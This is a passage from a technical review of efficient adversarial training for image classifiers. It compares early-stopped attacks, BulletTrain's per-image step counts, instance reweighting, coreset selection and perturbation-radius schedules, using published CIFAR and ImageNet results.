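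In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) later trained a WideResNet-34-10 with full ten-step attacks and kept the epoch with the best robust accuracy on the test images. It had 86.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% accuracy under PGD-20. The friendly model has 2.5 points more clean accuracy and 8 points less robust accuracy. Much of that difference probably comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the epoch and from their stronger penalty on large weights. Friendly training might gain as much from the same changes, so the original comparison for the standard loss can't show whether stopping the attack early helps.

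### More robustness or a different trade-off?

Two groups each trained models with early stopping and with full attacks, then compared them under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues compared P-SAT with standard adversarial training, and Yang and colleagues added PGD-K-τ with τ = 2 to TRADES.

| Comparison | Clean accuracy, full | Clean accuracy, early stopping | AutoAttack, full | AutoAttack, early stopping | Retention |
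|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SAT, CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-20 | 80.67% | 83.99% | 45.19% | 44.54% | 99% |
| P-SAT, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.18% | 86.84% | 49.72% | 50.75% | 102% |
| P-SAT, CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-20 | 51.76% | 57.90% | 21.93% | 22.93% | 105% |
| P-SAT, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 60.77% | 62.95% | 24.54% | 24.56% | 100% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.41% | 82.96% | 49.63% | 49.83% | 100% |

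Clean accuracy is higher in every row, while robust accuracy changes by at most one point. In the TRADES comparison, robust accuracy differs by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of either figure, so there is no sign of a gain in robustness. These comparisons are better than the original ones because standard training also has a well-chosen final epoch here.

If early stopping only traded robustness for clean accuracy, robust accuracy should have fallen by more than it did. The TRADES penalty gives an idea of the usual trade-off. In the original results, lowering λ from 6 to 1 with full attacks raised clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.5, or about 2 points lost for each point gained. At that rate, the 1.7 points of clean accuracy that early stopping added at λ = 6 should have reduced robust accuracy by about 3.4 points, but it fell by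 only 0.6. This estimate assumes a straight line between two distant settings, and TRADES may well lose less robustness per point gained when λ is lowered only slightly from 6.

Yang and colleagues provide a closer comparison with ARoW, their own variant of TRADES. It increases the penalty for images on which the attack leaves the correct class with a low probability. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several penalty weights and full attacks:

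| ARoW training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack, λ = 2.5 | 85.30% | 49.66% |
| Full attack, λ = 3 | 84.65% | 50.11% |
| Full attack, λ = 4 | 83.73% | 50.55% |
| Full attack, λ = 5 | 82.53% | 51.33% |
| Early stopping, τ = 2 | 86.21% | 50.07% |

With early stopping, robust accuracy is about the same as for the full attack with λ = 3, and clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher. That gain is about three times the half-point difference in clean accuracy between two repeated runs of the full attack with λ = 3.5. It seems likely that early stopping slightly improves the trade-off itself, although the improvement appears almost entirely as clean accuracy.

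On CIFAR-10, the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy gets worse at large radii. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained and tested at 16/255, P-SAT gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy and kept 94% of the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training. At 24/255, it gained 10.9 points but kept only 80%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, P-SAT improved both measures at 16/255, raising clean accuracy from 49.10% to 72.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.00% to 31.25%. Clean accuracy below 50% on ten easy classes suggests that standard training had trouble learning the task at all, much as it did on MNIST at a radius of 0.45. Cross-over mixture is a more convincing explanation in such cases than at 8/255.

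A further test confirms that friendly training gives a convolutional network genuine robustness. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked two friendly-trained CIFAR-10 models with the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. The first, apparently a ResNet, had 81.89% clean accuracy and 52.00% robust accuracy. The second, apparently a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), had 92.36% clean accuracy and 25.00% robust accuracy. The test did not include matching models trained on full attacks, so it is unclear whether early stopping, the architecture or the training recipe caused the transformer's low robust accuracy.

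### Saved steps and saved time

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also counted the backward passes the attack needed per image in each epoch, for three networks and for τ from 0 to 3. Standard adversarial training always needs ten. Friendly training needed clearly fewer, and fewer still at smaller τ. The count rose gradually during training and jumped slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate dropped.

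They interpret the rise as growing robustness, because the attack takes longer to succeed against a more robust model. But the count covers only training images. Rice and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, robust test error falls right after the first drop in the learning rate, then rises for the rest of training. The jump at epoch 90 may therefore mean that the model had begun to memorise its training images.

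The final accuracies give a rough estimate of the average number of steps late in training. The friendly model with the standard loss gets about 11% of clean test images wrong, and about 46% of test images withstand PGD-20. If the attack needs three steps for the remaining 43%, the average is 0.11 × 0 + 0.43 × 3 + 0.46 × 10 = 5.9 steps for τ = 0, and 7.0 for τ = 2. By the K+1 rule, this is 63% and 73% of the passes of PGD-10 training. The average should be lower in early epochs, when the model is easy to fool, but higher to the extent that models usually classify training images more robustly than test images. The saving also shrinks as the model becomes more robust, because every image that withstands the attack takes all ten steps.

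These figures are steps per image, but a graphics processor handles a whole batch at once. P-SAT's published algorithm and the released code for stopping by FOSC both keep finished images in the batch, so they save no time.

Ending the loop once every image has finished doesn't help much either. If 46% of images withstand the attack, a batch of 128 contains about 59 of them on average, and all of these need the full ten steps. Even if only 5% withstood it, about one batch in 700 would contain none.

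To save time, the program has to remove finished images after each check and continue with a smaller batch. In the three-image example with τ = 0, two images take part in the first three steps and one in the other seven, so the attack processes 13 images in total instead of 30. The ten steps must still run one after another, and a small batch may leave part of the processor idle, so the time falls by less than the computation does. Removing images can also slightly change the attack on the others if the network normalises its features over the batch.

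The checks also add a little computation. While an attack continues, each check adds none, because the next step needs the same forward pass. But when the attack on an image stops early, its last check takes a forward pass that no step uses. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, an attack step 2 and a weight update 3, the three images take 37 units with τ = 0, which is 54% of the 69 units they take with PGD-10. Counting passes alone gives a slightly lower figure, 48%.

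Zhang, Xu and colleagues report no training times, so it is unclear how much of the saving remains in practice. A shorter fixed attack such as PGD-5 also saves compute, and it needs no checks or shrinking batches. In the experiments of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, training with PGD-5 gave as much robustness as training with PGD-10. Late in training, friendly adversarial training averages six or seven steps, so it probably takes more compute than PGD-5. Its advantage would then have to be clean accuracy, which in those experiments was only 0.15 points higher with PGD-5 than with PGD-10.

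## Should each training image get its own number of steps?

Friendly adversarial training also varies the number of steps from image to image, but it gives most of them to images that withstand the attack. In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead estimate beforehand which correctly classified images the attack is likely to make the model misclassify, and give most of the steps to those.

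On CIFAR-10, BulletTrain kept nearly all the robust accuracy of ten-step TRADES in 45% of the time. At the same speed, it was 5.4 points more robust than TRADES with two steps for every image, but the step sizes may explain part of that lead. The tests also did not include AutoAttack. This matters because a related method that also puts less emphasis on hard-to-attack images turned out to be much less robust than it had appeared under PGD.

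### Outlier, boundary and robust images

Hua and colleagues sort the training images by how the current model handles them:

- *Outliers* are images that the model gets wrong even without an attack.
- *Boundary images* are images that the model gets right until the attack changes its answer.
- *Robust images* are images that the model gets right with and without the attack.

An image can move between groups as the weights change. Hua and colleagues expected attacks on boundary images to help most, because outliers are already too hard for the model, and robust images are still too easy after the attack for the model to learn much from them.

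They checked this on MNIST by giving each group in turn no attack steps. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs at a radius of 0.3. In every batch, a ten-step attack was first used to sort the images exactly into three groups. One group then got no steps, while the other two got between zero and seven. They tested the network against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

| Group without attack steps | Best robust accuracy |
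|---|---|
| None (seven steps for every image) | 90.6% |
| Outliers | about 91.6% |
| Robust images | 89.2% |
| Boundary images | below 40% |

The boundary images are clearly essential. The other two differences are small, and each figure is the best result from many combinations of step counts, whereas the baseline is a single setting. The one-point gain from not attacking the outliers could therefore be due to chance. The 1.4-point loss from not attacking the robust images is more convincing, because it appeared even though choosing the best of many results favours a gain.

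Some further evidence suggests that the hardest images help little. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes training on small subsets of CIFAR-10 in which half the images were ones that earlier models had often misclassified. Dropping that half late in training improved robustness. Hard images are much rarer in the full dataset, so the effect there should be smaller.

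### Sorting images before the attack

Exact sorting requires the full attack that BulletTrain is meant to avoid, so in practice the method has to guess. Outliers are easy to find, because TRADES and MART compute the model's answers on the clean images anyway. To separate the other two groups, Hua and colleagues use the *signed prediction variance*:

$$\operatorname{SVar}(x) = \pm\operatorname{Var}\big[p_1(x), \dots, p_C(x)\big]$$

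Here p₁ to p_C are the model's probabilities for the C classes. The sign is plus if the answer is right and minus if it is wrong. The variance is zero when all classes are equally probable and highest when one class has all the probability. With ten classes, a correct answer with 99% probability scores 0.088. A correct answer with 60% probability, and the other 40% on a single class, scores 0.042.

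The variance is only a rough measure of the distance to the decision boundary. If the correct class has 50% and the other nine share the rest equally, the score is 0.018. This is lower than for the near tie, even though each of the other classes has under 6%. Hua and colleagues found that the cross-entropy loss and the size of the gradient worked about equally well.

The method also needs a cut-off between boundary and robust images. For this it keeps a running estimate of the robust share, F_R, and updates it after every batch:

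$$F_R \leftarrow m\,F_R + (1-m)\,\gamma\,a$$

Here a is the share of images in the batch that the model still got right after the attack, and m sets how slowly the estimate changes. The factor γ, usually 0.8, lowers the estimate so that the method mistakes fewer boundary images for robust ones. In the next batch, the method treats the share F_R of images with the highest scores as robust and the remaining correctly classified images as boundary images. F_R starts at zero, so at first every correctly classified image gets the full attack.

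The factor γ has another use when robust images get no steps. These images pass the attack automatically because it leaves them unchanged. With γ = 1, a would always be at least F_R, so the estimate could never fall, however much robustness the model lost.

### What the sorting saves

In the main experiments, boundary images get ten steps, outliers none and robust images two or fewer. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, an average of 28% of the images counted as boundary images, 54% as robust and 18% as outliers. With two steps for robust images, training takes

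$$0.28\cdot 10 + 0.54\cdot 2 + 0.18\cdot 0 + 1 = 4.88$$

passes per batch, compared with 11 for ten steps on every image. This is 44% of the compute, or a speed-up of 2.3×. The boundary images take 72% of the attack steps.

This formula fits the case where the processor is always busy, so the time depends on how many images it handles. Hua and colleagues write that it assumes unlimited parallel hardware, but on such hardware there would be no speed-up, because the ten steps for boundary images must still run one after another.

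BulletTrain cut TRADES training from 44.8 hours to about 20 on a single NVIDIA GPU, a measured speed-up of 2.2×. This is close to the formula's value partly because BulletTrain, unlike friendly adversarial training, sets the step counts before the attack begins and can split each batch into groups by then. The groups can still be small, since a batch of 128 would contain about 36 boundary images, and this might leave part of a larger GPU idle.

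### Accuracy with TRADES and MART

All the runs in this table use CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10 and a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. The TRADES penalty has a weight of 6.

| Loss | Attack in training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Retention | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Ten steps for every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 100% | 1.0× |
| TRADES | BulletTrain, 2 steps for robust images | 85.89% | 56.35% | 100% | 2.2× |
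| TRADES | BulletTrain, 0 steps for robust images | 87.50% | 52.10% | 92% | 2.7× |
| TRADES | *You Only Propagate Once* | 89.95% | 46.60% | 82% | 3.1× |
| TRADES | One step for every image | 93.94% | 4.48% | 8% | 3.7× |
| MART | Ten steps for every image | 84.17% | 57.39% | 100% | 1.0× |
| MART | BulletTrain, 2 steps for robust images | 86.60% | 58.74% | 102% | 1.9× |
| MART | BulletTrain, 1 step for robust images | 87.12% | 58.11% | 101% | 2.1× |
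| MART | One step for every image | 93.95% | 0.20% | 0% | 4.0× |

With TRADES, BulletTrain loses 0.3 points of robust accuracy and gains a point of clean accuracy. Removing the two attack steps for robust images lowers robust accuracy by 4.3 points. As on MNIST, images that look robust still need some attack during training to stay robust.

BulletTrain's gain with MART depends on the baseline. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured 58.24% accuracy under PGD-20 for a published MART model. Against that figure, BulletTrain's advantage shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.5 when robust images get two steps, and disappears when they get one.

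Hua and colleagues also tested the TRADES models with longer attacks. Under PGD-100 with ten restarts, robust accuracy was 54.32% with BulletTrain and 54.33% without it. Under PGD-1000 with five restarts, the figures were 54.41% and 54.49%, respectively. The results with and without BulletTrain are very close, but a longer PGD attack does not detect every kind of false robustness.

Apart from the small MNIST experiment, all the adversarial results come from CIFAR-10, and the other experiments test common corruptions such as noise and blur. The method could behave differently on a harder dataset such as CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained models get about 40% of clean CIFAR-100 images wrong, so BulletTrain would leave a much larger part of the training set without any attack. That would save more compute, but it is unclear how much robustness would remain.

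### BulletTrain and uniform attacks at the same speed

The most useful experiment compares BulletTrain with TRADES training that uses two to five steps for every image. In this experiment, BulletTrain gives robust images two steps and boundary images three to six.

| Steps for every image | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Speed-up | BulletTrain's boundary steps | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
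| 2 | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.0× | 3 | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.0× |
| 3 | 84.47% | 53.52% | 2.5× | 4 | 86.17% | 55.77% | 2.8× |
| 4 | 84.23% | 53.95% | 2.2× | 5 | 85.89% | 56.17% | 2.7× |
| 5 | 84.12% | 54.45% | 1.8× | 6 | 86.28% | 56.0% | 2.6× |

BulletTrain keeps 99% of the robust accuracy of ten-step TRADES, while giving every image two steps keeps 89%. Both runs have a measured speed-up of 3.0× and a theoretical speed-up of 3.7×. The theoretical figure corresponds to about two attack steps per image on average, so the runs use the same number of steps and only distribute them differently. Their equal measured times suggest that splitting the batches adds little overhead.

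The distribution of steps may not cause the whole gap. BulletTrain with three steps for boundary images also beats three steps for every image by 2.4 points, even though none of its images gets more than three steps and most get fewer. Longer attacks on the important images can't explain that gain. Robust accuracy is also nearly the same whether boundary images get three, six or ten steps.

BulletTrain also differs from the uniform attacks in that it does not attack outliers and may use better step sizes. Skipping outliers gained at most a point on MNIST. BulletTrain's two steps for robust images are 0.85ε each, so together they can easily cross from the clean image to the edge of the ball. The uniform attacks extend the one-step recipe of Wong and colleagues, whose settings may not suit several steps. For plain PGD-2, the choice of step size and starting point changed robust accuracy by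 three points. The uniform baseline also looks rather weak because five uniform steps lose 2.2 points here, whereas PGD-5 lost nothing in the experiments of Tsiligkaridis and Roberts.

A uniform attack that used BulletTrain's step sizes and skipped outliers would show how much the sorting contributes. Another good control would keep BulletTrain's step counts but assign them at random to correctly classified images.

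### Step counts as loss weights

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, also treat easily attacked images as more important, but they change the loss instead of the attack. They run all K steps on every image and count how many steps, κ, start while the model's answer is still right. The image's loss then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(c + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

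where c is a constant. After a first phase with equal weights, the method rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. With c = 0 and K = 10, the weights before rescaling are:

| κ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

Images that withstand the whole attack therefore have almost no influence on training. The method still attacks them with all ten steps, so it takes 11 passes per batch and saves no compute. It aims to stop the growing number of robust images from dominating training, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues regard as a cause of overfitting.

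The results looked strong under PGD-20. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, robust accuracy at the best epoch rose from 51.96% to 57.81%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. At the last epoch, robust accuracy was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then changed the attack by multiplying the model's raw class scores by 10 before computing the loss. The same class still has the highest score, so the model's answers stay the same, but the gradient that the attack follows changes. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, which is below the 46.73% of standard training. The same change made the attack weaker against the standard model.

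The likely reason is that the cross-entropy gradient raises each wrong class's score in proportion to that class's probability. If the correct class has a score of 1.0 and two wrong classes have 0.8 and 0.2, the stronger wrong class gets 65% of the upward push and the weaker one 35%, so the attack pushes towards both at once. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, the stronger class gets 99.8%. Ordinary PGD can therefore fail against a model that gives similar scores to many classes, even if that model is not hard to fool.

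Testing with more attack steps doesn't solve this problem. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 PGD steps with a very small step size barely lowered the accuracy of the reweighted model. The PGD-100 and PGD-1000 tests of BulletTrain could have missed the same weakness.

AutoAttack does reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues found that the reweighted model held up against AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD but did much worse against the other three attacks, including the one that uses no gradients. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports the same pattern and suggests that such methods reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too much. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resist all attacks equally well.

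BulletTrain should be at less risk, because it weights the losses equally and still attacks robust images with two steps. Its version that uses no steps on robust images is closer to the reweighting method. Running AutoAttack on both versions would show whether either has the problem, and would take little compute.

### Attacking only a subset of the images

A more drastic way to save computation is to leave many images out of the attack. In *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of data selection as relatively underexplored in adversarial training. They list methods that choose which images to attack, rules of thumb for discarding images, and *coresets*, which are small subsets that stand in for the whole training set.

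Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, brought coresets to adversarial training. They look for a subset S of the training set V, and weights w, that make this difference as small as possible:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta L_i - \sum_{j\in S} w_j\,\nabla_\theta L_j\Big\|$$

Here L_i is the loss on the attacked version of image i. If the difference is small, an update on the subset moves the weights in nearly the same direction as an update on all the images. The procedure is:

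1. Train on all the images for the first part of the run.
2. Attack the whole training set and compute the gradients for the network's last layer, which takes far less compute than computing them for every layer.
3. Choose a subset with a greedy algorithm. To save time, it picks whole groups of 20 images.
4. Train on attacked copies of the subset only, and choose a new subset every 20 epochs.

The subset contains half of CIFAR-10's training images. An extended version, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022), adds larger networks and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These are its results with GradMatch, one of the two greedy algorithms. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

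| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean, all images | Clean, coreset | Robust, all images | Robust, coreset | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 83.14% | 80.67% | 41.39% | 45.23% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 85.41% | 83.07% | 44.19% | 41.52% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 86.25% | 83.47% | 45.49% | 42.16% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 86.75% | 84.54% | 45.08% | 47.83% | 50% |
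| ImageNet-100, ResNet-34 | Standard | 67.10% | 65.18% | 40.52% | 40.72% | 47% |

Training time falls by about half, and clean accuracy drops by two to three points every time. The change in robust accuracy ranges from −3.3 to +3.8 points without a clear pattern. Overfitting in the full runs probably explains the gains in robust accuracy, since a subset can hardly contain more information than the whole training set.

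A much simpler baseline, training on all the images for half as many epochs, supports this reading. With the standard loss, it gave the WideResNet 48.86% robust accuracy, 3.4 points more than the full-length run and 6.7 points more than the coreset run, which also took longer. Adding coreset selection to the shorter run halved the time again, from 1,024 to 523 minutes, with 48.98% robust accuracy and 2.5 points less clean accuracy. But training on all the images for a quarter of the original epochs would take about as long, and *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* does not include that run.

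Choosing a new subset every epoch instead of every ten raised robust accuracy slightly, to 49.77%, but made training take 11% longer.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried adding the unselected images back as clean examples, which amounts to giving them zero attack steps. On the ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 80.67% to 84.31%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.23% to 40.05%. So leaving an image out can be better for robustness than training on it with zero steps, which favours clean accuracy.

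The effect of leaving some images clean may depend on which ones. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simple attack to find the images on which the model is easily fooled, then attacks only those during training and leaves the others clean. It reports comparable robustness and training that is 2 to 3.5 times faster.

### Newer selection methods

Recent work has mostly replaced BulletTrain's graded step counts with a choice between a full attack and none. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a quarter of each batch with PGD-10, favouring images near the decision boundary. They measure closeness by the *margin*, the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score. An image's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the margin's absolute value, so an image the model gets only just wrong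 is as likely to be chosen as one it gets only just right.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this gave 40.25% robust accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for full attacks and 30.23% for a random quarter. The test attack looks weak, however, because a network trained only on clean images still had 11.55% robust accuracy, and a strong attack normally leaves close to zero. Ye, Wang and Bhandare describe the speed-up as nearly a factor of two, but their times of 198.53 and 255.62 minutes give 1.3×.

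The advantage of margins did not appear in a later comparison. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argue that a large margin at one point is weak evidence about the points around it. Their method, AGAT, shifts, distorts or partly erases each image and measures how much the class scores change relative to the change in the pixels. It then attacks the 20 or 30% of each batch with the largest ratios. They prove that this ratio never exceeds the model's greatest sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the image, but only if the altered image stays in that neighbourhood. Erasing part of an image changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so the result provides little information about the ball that the attack searches.

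They trained a PreActResNet-18 with each method and tested it with PGD-50. The last column adds the AutoAttack results that Teymourian and colleagues obtained with PGD-2 on the same kind of network.

| Dataset | Full PGD-10 | AGAT, 20% | Margin, 20% | Random 20% | AGAT's relative time | PGD-2, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 38.49% | 31.92% | 31.95% | 86% | 42.30% |
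| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 18.27% | 12.83% | 10.22% | 44% | 20.72% |
| TinyImageNet | 8.81% | 12.90% | 5.85% | 8.79% | 50% | 14.79% |

Selection by margin was clearly better than random selection only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it took about 100 minutes, compared with 19 for full PGD training, so the selection took far more time than it saved.

AGAT beat full PGD-10 on all three datasets, but that baseline scored low. PGD-2 did better than AGAT everywhere, even though it was tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD-50 attack used on AGAT. AGAT's short training runs probably explain part of that gap, since its CIFAR-10 model trained for less than 20 minutes. AGAT's 56% time saving on CIFAR-100 may come partly from a difference in how the baseline ran. AGAT took about 16 minutes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Full PGD training took twice as long on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets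 have the same number of images of the same size.

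## Is it better to vary the size of the perturbation than the number of steps?

BulletTrain gives some images more attack steps than others, but it uses the same perturbation radius ε for all of them. A larger radius also makes an attack stronger, because the attack can change each pixel by more, and several methods adjust the radius during training or from image to image. On their own, these methods save little or no compute, because an attack of K steps takes the same number of passes at any radius. But increasing the radius during training can make it succeed where a fixed radius fails. In friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, doubling the radius raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

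### Radius and search quality

Researchers use "attack strength" in two senses. Cai and colleagues mean how close an attack comes to the highest loss in the ε-ball, which depends on the number of steps. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) mean the size of the perturbation.

The toy image with two pixels shows the effect of perturbation size separately from that of the number of steps. Changing the pixels by a and b changes the loss by 3a + b − 0.6ab. The attacks start from the clean image, and each step is half the radius for PGD-2 and a quarter of the radius for PGD-10.

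| Attack | Passes per batch | Change in loss, radius 4 | Change in loss, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 3 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 17.6 | 54.4 |

PGD-10 finds the highest loss in both balls. At a radius of 4, going from two steps to ten raises the loss from 12 to 17.6 and takes eight more passes. Doubling the radius with two steps raises it to 24 and takes no extra passes. But no point in the smaller ball has a loss that high, so the model trains against changes that an attacker limited to 4 levels cannot make. PGD-2 also falls further short of the best possible attack as the radius grows, finding 68% of the highest loss at a radius of 4 and only 44% at 8.

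In one-step training on real images, the quality of the search also matters more at a larger radius. Teymourian and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 with several one-step methods at different radii. At 4/255, N-FGSM, MultiGrad and their own method, SORA, all had between 66.4% and 66.9% accuracy under PGD-10. At 16/255, N-FGSM had 29.23%, SORA 27.12% and MultiGrad 0.00%.

### Growing the radius during training

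The usual reason to start with a small radius is that training can fail completely at a large one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss did not fall at large radii, and changing the network, the optimiser, the learning rate or the PGD settings made little difference. Starting from a model trained against smaller perturbations solved the problem. On CIFAR-10, weights trained at 8/255 made training possible at 16/255 and 32/255. Weights from ordinary training did not help.

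Ding and colleagues explain this with the *margin* of an image, which here means the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. If the training radius is larger than the margin, lowering the loss at that radius does not necessarily increase the margin. Suppose a wrong class overtakes the correct one when the pixels change by 4 levels, and leads by 2 points at 8 levels. Training at a radius of 8 may cut that lead to 1.5 points while shrinking the margin from 4 levels to 3. If the radius is smaller than the margin, training raises a lower bound on the margin. Margins are close to zero early in training, so a small initial radius makes sense.

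The tests used CIFAR-10, ten-step attacks and a WideResNet-28-4. In the runs with a growing radius, the radius increased linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs, about a third of training. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under both repeated PGD attacks on the model itself and attacks transferred from many other models.

| Final training radius | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 24/255 |
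|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Fixed | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| 8/255 | Growing | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% | 1.48% |
| 16/255 | Fixed | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| 16/255 | Growing | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% | 6.54% |
| 24/255 | Fixed | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% |
| 24/255 | Growing | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% |

The schedule prevented training from failing at 24/255, where the fixed radius gave a model barely better than guessing. However, the resulting model was robust only at smaller radii, and it was no better than guessing against attacks of 24/255, the size it was trained for. At 8/255, the schedule made almost no difference.

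Increasing the radius didn't help in every difficult case either. *FrameShield* (2025), a method for detecting unusual events in video, raised the radius from 0.1/255 to 2/255 and found no significant improvement over a fixed one.

### Fine-tuning a model that has never seen an attack

The gains are much larger when training starts from a model pretrained on a large set of clean images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted six such models to five smaller datasets of aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and general objects. With a fixed radius, the models were slow to begin learning the new task. At 4/255, one model's validation accuracy first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 of 50 on the general objects, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays were associated with lower final accuracy.

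Ngnawé and colleagues argue that strong perturbations distort the features that the model needs for the new task. Their method, Epsilon-Scheduling, therefore lets the model learn the task first:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

Here t is the epoch and ε_g the target radius. They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37, based on the slowest case in their first experiments, and used the same values everywhere. Besides clean and robust accuracy, they report *expected robustness*, the average accuracy over all radii from zero to the target:

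$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

These are averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset. The test attack is ten steps of APGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

| Target radius | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Fixed | 38.2% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| 4/255 | Epsilon-Scheduling | 76.2% | 36.0% | 56.6% |
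| 8/255 | Fixed | 19.4% | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 8/255 | Epsilon-Scheduling | 69.3% | 21.7% | 44.5% |

Clean accuracy and expected robustness rose in every combination. In four cases that Ngnawé and colleagues also tested with AutoAttack, the scheduled models' robust accuracy was only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower than under APGD.

The averages mostly reflect cases where the fixed radius failed. Where the fixed radius worked, the schedule mainly traded robustness for clean accuracy. A Swin transformer on the general objects gained 5.5 points of clean accuracy at 4/255 and lost 0.8 points of robust accuracy. The trade was worse for a ConvNeXt model that had already been adversarially trained, which gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy on aircraft and lost 12.3 points of robust accuracy. Such a loss can be obscured in expected robustness, which also counts accuracy on clean and barely changed images.

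Raising the radius gradually matters as much as starting with clean examples. When the radius jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12, the Swin transformer's clean accuracy on cars ended at 1.90%, compared with 84.70% for the gradual schedule. A similar jump in delayed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 didn't cause this failure, so the gradual rise may matter more for harder tasks or for fine-tuning.

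A schedule of step counts probably couldn't replace this schedule of perturbation sizes. Even a one-step attack normally moves every pixel by the full radius, so the model would face large perturbations from the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test a schedule of step counts. Their schedule saves little compute, because it uses seven attack steps whenever the radius is above zero. Skipping the attack in the first 12 epochs, when the radius is zero, would reduce training to 79% of the passes needed with a fixed radius.

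### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues also set the radius separately for each image. Their max-margin training looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the model and trains on the image at that point, which lies on the decision boundary. Lowering the loss there means that the wrong class no longer catches up at that distance, so the margin grows. The search works as follows:

1. Attack the image with PGD-10, using its margin from the previous epoch as the radius.
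2. If the attack succeeds, look for a shorter perturbation in the same direction. If it fails, look for a longer one.
3. Halve the remaining interval ten times to find the point where the answer changes.

Images the model misclassifies contribute only their clean loss. Once an image's margin exceeds a limit, d_max, training no longer maximizes it.

The method takes more compute than ordinary adversarial training because each halving needs a forward pass and the weight update uses both the clean and the attacked image. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, a correctly classified image takes up to 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 units, compared with 23 for PGD-10 training.

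| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, fixed 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
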